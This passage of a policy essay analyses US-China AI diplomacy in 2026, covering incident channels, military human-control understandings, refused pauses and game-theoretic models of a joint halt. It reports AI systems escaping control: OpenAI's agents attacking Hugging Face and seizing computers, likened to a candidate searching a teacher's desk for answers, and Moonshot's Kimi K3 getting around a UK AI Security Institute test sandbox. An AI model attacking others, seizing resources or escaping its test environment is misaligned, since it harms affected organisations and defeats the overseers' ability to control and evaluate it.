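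The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Neither test would clearly cover the case if the agents had only taken over OpenAI's own research cluster, although an AI seizing its developer's computers is strong evidence that control may fail. A channel built around damage to outsiders could therefore miss the warnings that matter most for a decision about frontier development.

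Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The channel could then give the other side evidence it would not otherwise see, while reducing the American lead only a little. But the United States would have to reveal something about its most advanced models, and Triolo expected the channel to last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

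### Shenzhen in November

Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. The next day Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents had not discussed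 what "minimum" would mean.

Bessent described a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements issued after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are major and how much a human must do.

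It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. WGCU and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describe the presidents' agreement but mention no separate session of the dialogue. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

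Trump still rejected broad limits. On the day he met Xi, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

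| Measure | American response by late November 2026 | Effect on American frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| **Channel for AI incidents** | accepted, with "incident" undefined | none |
| **Humans involved in major military actions** | accepted, according to Bessent | none |
| **Outside auditors for AI companies** | accepted as a voluntary accord | little |
| **Restrictions on releasing some models** | imposed or negotiated at home | delays sales, but training can continue |
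| **"Joint guardrails" with China** | accepted in principle | unknown until someone defines them |
| **International control of AI** | refused | could have slowed or stopped it |
| **A pause** | refused | would have stopped it for a time |

The United States has accepted measures that preserve its lead and refused those that could end that lead, a pattern that resembles the earlier decisions about nuclear weapons. Only "joint guardrails" could depart from this pattern, depending on what the two governments put in them.

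### Who believes in AGI, and who asks for limits

It is hard to tell whether Trump is convinced of AGI. He said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", but he calls all AI super intelligence, so he may have meant the AI industry. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also defended selling older chips to China by arguing that China would otherwise make its own, which is an ordinary trade argument.

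Trump sees some danger in AI. In Shenzhen, he called it "almost completely good" but said it had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He may have meant hackers, job losses or loss of control.

Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that American companies at the frontier provide the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Like Reagan with missile defence, he treats the technology as protection against the threat it creates. He emphasises the dangers of cyberattacks and of powerful models in the hands of terrorists or criminals. A lead could help with those dangers, but it would not help if the leading American system itself escaped control.

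Some people around these officials have stronger beliefs about AGI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that many in the American policy community are so sure AGI will be transformative that they can't believe China isn't pursuing it too. Some suspect that China's stated focus on applications hides a secret AGI programme. Someone who thinks this way will struggle to believe a Chinese promise to halt, even if China has little interest in AGI.

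Members of Congress have proposed limits of very different scope. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence in the stricter sense. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two narrower bills in June to preserve human accountability and skills in the armed forces, and Congress has passed neither.

The heads of AI companies are more likely than officials to describe AGI as both near and dangerous. Amodei and Altman have asked governments to act. Even leaders within one company do not all draw the same conclusion. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Two months earlier, the head of Meta had seen no need for the industry to slow down.

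Employees who signed the July letter wrote explicitly about losing control. They may not be typical of their colleagues, because the most worried had the most reason to sign. But they are more credible than a similar number of outsiders, because they understand the technology well and work for companies that would lose revenue if its development slowed.

Voters' beliefs about AGI are harder to infer from their actions so far. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unchecked growth of data centres, but WGCU attributes criticism of these sites to noise and environmental damage. A voter who opposes a data centre in her county may not object to one elsewhere.

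Some of the Americans most convinced of AGI ask for limits, and the officials who refuse those limits talk much more about winning than about losing control. This weakens the simple claim that belief in AGI makes people unwilling to stop.

The companies' requests do not show that a government with the same beliefs would sign a limit. A chief executive who supports a limit on every company gives up some income, but his company keeps its place among its American rivals. A president who signs a limit with China may give up his country's lead. The employees also asked for a coordinated slowdown, and most have presumably continued to build AI in the meantime. Players in a prisoner's dilemma behave this way, though some critics may call it hypocrisy.

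### Limits that suit the companies

A company may also ask for rules because they hurt its competitors more. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, which customers can use only through the company, and strict rules could be hardest on the open models that compete with them.

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face made the opposite case to the Security Council. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. He thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a greater danger than powerful AI itself. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has as clear an interest in openness as Anthropic and OpenAI have in closed models.

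The effect of a rule is more informative than the motives of the people who propose it. Suppose every new model needed tests costing $50 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half of it. If a rule instead required a 90-day wait before a company could use its most capable model to build the next one, the leading companies would lose the most, because smaller companies have no such models. A company that supports only the first kind of rule may be protecting its market, but Amodei supports both kinds.

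The AI companies' self-interest is a good reason to write the rules carefully, but it does not make the warning about AI false. It also does little to explain why the government refuses coordinated pacing. Officials who simply did what the largest AI companies wanted would have had a reason to support pacing after Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

### Could Washington have obtained more from China?

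Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thought talks could help the two governments understand the risks and build confidence, according to VOA.

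The earlier example of two overconfident governments supports part of McGuire's argument. Both refused a joint halt when they put the danger at 2 percent, but both would want one if they put it at 8 percent. His explanation is therefore strongest if neither government thinks loss of control is likely.

The Center for American Progress draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. It argues that the two governments need a shared interest in avoiding loss of control, and can negotiate without trusting each other. Before the September talks, it urged American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and then ask directly whether China would discuss ways to pace AI development. It also proposed five results:

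1. an emergency channel between the two governments;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public;
5. a statement by both presidents about loss of control and efforts to pace the frontier.

The summit produced the first of these in principle. The dialogue has a timetable, but it is a weaker version of the third because its announced subject is risks and benefits, with no mention of pacing. The two governments announced no definition of a threat and no agreement to publish safety research. Xi has called for human control and Trump for guardrails, but they have not jointly promised to explore a slower pace.

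The November meeting slightly favours those who argue for asking for more. Within two months of a summit that McGuire thought might be close to the most that was possible, the presidents had added an understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails, even though Washington had just tightened its chip controls. But the additions were vague and slowed neither side's progress at the frontier. They do not show that China would have accepted a real limit, or that the United States would have offered one.

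An American proposal would test McGuire's view better than further argument would. China might refuse inspections or demand an end to the chip controls. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, describes the evidence that China wants to manage AI jointly as sparse so far. Even so, the United States would risk little by asking, because it would not have to slow down until it had an agreement it could verify.

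### Why Washington refuses

Bessent says he rejects a pause because he distrusts China. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it matters for a joint halt only if officials already think AI is dangerous enough to justify one that China would honor. In the game described earlier, a leader that puts the danger at 8 percent wants a joint halt only if the chance of China secretly continuing is below about 10 percent. A leader that puts the danger at 2 percent refuses even if China is certain to comply.

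Distrust of China also does little to explain the limits Washington has accepted. The understanding on military AI has no known means of verification, yet Bessent called it very important. Officials seem able to accept an unverified Chinese promise when it does not require the United States to slow down. Distrust is a reason to oppose rules that slow only American companies, but not rules that apply equally to models Chinese companies sell in the United States.

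American confidence in winning would explain more of the record. Trump says the country is leading "by a lot", and a country that feels sure of winning has less to gain from a joint halt. But American officials often sound both confident in the lead and anxious about it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who said stricter chip controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be far enough.

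Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this anxiety persists because people keep finding Chinese strengths outside the models themselves. They cite engineers returning from the United States, though 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. They also note that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of limited use for training AI without advanced chips. Some of the anxiety is reasonable, because a rival could steal a model or conceal one. But if no lead is ever large enough, the United States will never slow down under a policy of getting further ahead first.

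If officials treat the American lead as large when they discuss a treaty and as fragile when they discuss a pause at home, they can reject both. An official who expected a close race should be more interested in a joint halt that inspectors could verify.

Domestic interests also fit the record well. Trump has said he will not accept a cost of trillions of dollars, and he opposed controls on AI even when no Chinese promise was involved. He also wants more data centres and has threatened to penalise companies that build them abroad. His promise of joint guardrails came after Republican losses in the midterms and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing suggests that domestic pressure can also push him towards limits, but does not prove that it did so in this case.

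Officials' doubt that AI will escape human control explains the most. It fits their focus on hackers and hostile states, their willingness to restrict who can use a model but not how capable the next one becomes, and Trump's description of AI as almost completely good. It also explains why they have not tested their distrust of China by offering to stop if Beijing does. Officials who saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would have a strong reason to find out whether Beijing would agree.

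The best explanation is therefore that the administration values AI highly, for economic and strategic reasons, and does not take the risk of losing control of it seriously enough to give up much of that value. If it took that risk more seriously, distrust of China would become a larger obstacle. The evidence is mostly public statements, and officials may be more frightened than they admit, because a government about to negotiate has reasons to look content with the race. Distrust would become the better explanation if Washington proposed a verifiable joint limit and withdrew only after China refused inspections. If officials acknowledged a serious chance of losing control and still refused a limit they could verify, the better explanation would be confidence that the United States would win.

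## Whether China would restrain itself if it led

When Bessent said that China would not pause, he was talking about a country that is behind. Americans who want to stay ahead usually also assume that China would not hold back if it led. If China would in fact hold back, coming second would be less disastrous for the United States, and slowing down would be less risky.

China has not led in frontier AI, so most of the evidence comes from its behaviour as a follower. That makes Chinese support for limits hard to interpret, because a follower gains from a halt even if it has no fear of AI. In the game used earlier, victory is worth 10, defeat −10 and catastrophe −90. Suppose a joint halt also costs each state 2 in lost growth. How much danger China must see before it prefers the halt then depends on its chance of winning:

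| China's chance of winning | Prefers a joint halt if it puts the danger |
|---|---|
| **20%** | at any level, even zero |
| **50%** | above 2.2% |
| **80%** | above 8.3% |

In the first row, China wants a halt because it would probably lose the race. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946, when it had no atomic bomb and proposed that every country renounce the weapon. China's consent would be evidence of how much it fears AI only in the other two rows. China may be nearer the middle row than the first. Chris McGuire argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it is close enough to believe it can catch up.

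### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since September 2024. NDTV's *Explained* describes a safety framework issued that month under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In it, regulators could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. A year later, in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, they added that such an AI might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also made preventing loss of control a governance principle, which an expert on the regulator's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 with an updated classification of risks and new recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech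 Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Xi Jinping now uses similar language. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He repeated the first point to Trump in November, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An earlier edition of MIRI's collection quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. MIRI compiled these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is favourable.

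The starkest warning came in November 2026 from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

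Party writers tend to combine such warnings with a demand that development continue. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the Hugging Face attack for Qiushi's website, Zhong (2026) compares OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and treats the risk as real, but concludes that countries must on no account refuse to develop AI and should speed up governance as they go. Zhong blames the United States for the attack, saying it left AI to the market and paid too little attention to safety.

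A government that interpreted the attack this way could easily decide that its own laboratories were safer. In the earlier example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning refused a joint halt if it put its own risk at 2 percent, even though it put its rival's at 20 percent. So China could take loss of control seriously, expect Americans to cause it, and still continue its own frontier development.

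Other Party writing gives officials more reason for confidence. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), describes AI as a tool of production with no independent consciousness or judgement, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. A Qiushi commentary by Wen (2026) is titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a human tool"). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* finds that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Policymakers who believe this have good reason to write safety rules but little reason to stop development.

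At least one Chinese expert, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone further. He told People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, that he would rather slow down slightly and secure safety first than rush humanity into a danger it could not recover from. He doubted that human feedback, the usual way of teaching AI human values, would work on a superintelligence. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The Party evidently tolerates this opinion, but that does not mean it has adopted it as policy.

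### Two accounts of the Geneva talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation's high hopes soon faded. The Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the talks to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

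Sun (2026), a scholar writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a milder account of the meeting in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He writes that the two sides discussed AI risks, global governance and issues of mutual concern, and he considers the meeting a cautious but meaningful step. His account is not an official record. The accounts are compatible, since a Chinese delegation could well have counted export controls as an issue of mutual concern.

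If the Americans' account is right, fear of losing control of AI did not guide Chinese diplomacy in 2024. Yet Chinese regulators published their loss-of-control scenario only four months later. The diplomats may have been less worried than the regulators, or they may have played down the danger to keep up the pressure over export controls. Sullivan instead thinks Chinese officials were less convinced of AGI than Americans were, and so found loss of control "a bit abstract".

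The evidence from Geneva is also old. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks after a two-year freeze, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports cautious optimism among Chinese experts. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should advance AI safety together"), saw the two countries beginning to agree that AI safety is important.

China would probably still suspect a trap if it led in AI. It now suspects the United States of proposing limits to keep it behind. When American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. If China were ahead, it could suspect the United States of asking for a halt to catch up.

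### Why a leading China might stop

The best reason to expect restraint is that the Chinese state has shown little sign of racing to AGI. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no evidence of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They wrote in The Wire China that it was unclear whether China's top leaders saw AGI as a desirable goal. Rendall and colleagues judged in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "multiple races", in fields such as manufacturing and humanoid robots.

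A China that led in AI but still valued it mainly for use in its factories would give up less by stopping. If it valued victory at only 5, defeat at −5 and a halt at 0, and had an 80 percent chance of winning, it would refuse to stop until the danger reached 3.2 percent, instead of the usual 6.25 percent.

China's chip purchases also suggest it is not in a hurry. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, while trying to build their own chip industry. He thought they were probably many years behind. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power by 2028 would probably buy every chip it could get. If Bessent is right, Beijing cares more about long-term independence than speed. But he was defending the administration's chip policy,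 and Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad.

The Party's need for control at home is another reason for caution. An AI that nobody could correct would threaten its rule, and so might a private company that controlled a superintelligence. If Chinese leaders counted the end of Party rule as part of the catastrophe, and so doubled the harm they assigned to it from 90 to 180, the refusal threshold would again fall from 6.25 to 3.2 percent. But the same concern could make them want AGI more. An obedient superintelligence would be a very powerful tool of control, and if a company threatened the Party's rule, the Party could take over its project without stopping the work.

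Beijing could probably impose a halt on its companies more easily than Washington could. That doesn't make a halt more likely, because Beijing could use the same authority to speed up development, for example by ordering laboratories to pool their chips. Yang counts the state's ability to concentrate resources on key technologies among China's advantages in AI. The state's authority over private companies may also be weakening. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw a 2025 law protecting these companies as a sign of more relaxed state control.

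### Why it might not

China's modest aims may reflect a shortage of chips and money. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that China had not fallen behind on purpose. He doubted that it was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of the risks. The heads of its leading laboratories had complained openly about their lack of computing power, and Mythos had impressed many Chinese engineers "to the point of despair". Sheehan added that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion.

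This seriously weakens any inference from what China does now to what it would do if it led. To take the lead, China would presumably have to overcome these shortages. If they explain why it concentrates on applications, its aims would probably grow as the shortages eased.

Some Chinese companies already have larger aims. Alibaba has announced plans to build superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu now speak publicly about AGI, though Xiao notes that they also stress safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were writing about policy advisers and the state, so they could have been right about both even if companies were more ambitious. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies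 are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may be underestimating both the danger and the potential gains.

Chinese officials could come to share the companies' view of what AGI would bring. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo wrote that officials in Beijing knew of the American idea that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. Chinese regulators have already accepted one of that idea's main premises, that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence, which they describe in their 2025 framework. If it can, a lead of a few months could become very large.

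Suppose China has an 80 percent chance of winning and puts the danger at 5 percent. If it values victory at 5, it wants a joint halt, because the danger is above the 3.2 percent threshold for preferring one. If success leads it to value victory at 10 and defeat at −10, the threshold rises to 6.25 percent and it refuses. Chinese officials could then reject a halt while still giving the same speeches about loss of control and meaning them.

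Triolo's account of Dario Amodei may be an American example of success changing someone's view of the race. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he ran one of the leading AI companies, and Triolo regarded him as a staunch supporter of winning the race. China's rapid progress in those years, rather than his own success, may have changed his position. He has since asked for a slower pace that would still keep the American lead.

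The arguments somewhat favor the view that China would not accept a full halt if it led. The best reasons to expect restraint are that China doesn't seem to be racing and doesn't seem to put a very high value on AGI, but both could change if it took the lead. It is easier to imagine China accepting safety rules, because its officials have consistently supported them and it could follow them without giving up its lead. On this evidence, China would probably behave much as the United States has.

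### Costly limits as a test

Beijing could give much better evidence of restraint than speeches by accepting a limit that hurt its own laboratories while they were level with American ones or ahead. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China would restrain itself if it led. She puts the probability of another speech by Xi about human control at 90 percent if China would restrain itself and 80 percent if it would not. The speech should then raise her estimate to only 53 percent. If China capped its own training runs while its models matched American ones, and she thought this eight times as likely from a China that would restrain itself as from one that would not, her estimate should rise to 89 percent.

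The absence of such a cap is weak evidence of how China would act if it led. In the game, a state whose rival is racing always does better by racing too, so even a badly frightened China might not stop alone. China has also had little opportunity to give up a lead at the frontier. A fairer test would be whether China, once level or ahead, would sign a joint limit that inspectors could verify.

The measures China has accepted so far require it to give up less. The November understanding on military AI restricts how armed forces use the technology but does not limit its development. CNA describes a domestic system of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Such rules can delay a product, but a laboratory can satisfy them and still train a more capable model. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its AI companies.

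China already leads in open models. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the world standard for them. A company cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it, according to NDTV. Beijing could require companies to hold back the weights of their most capable models until the models pass tests for this kind of behaviour. This would only partly show whether China would restrain itself if it led, because it would limit release and not development, but China would have to give something up in a field where it is ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the government unlikely to reduce its support for open models, because they bring China influence and goodwill abroad.
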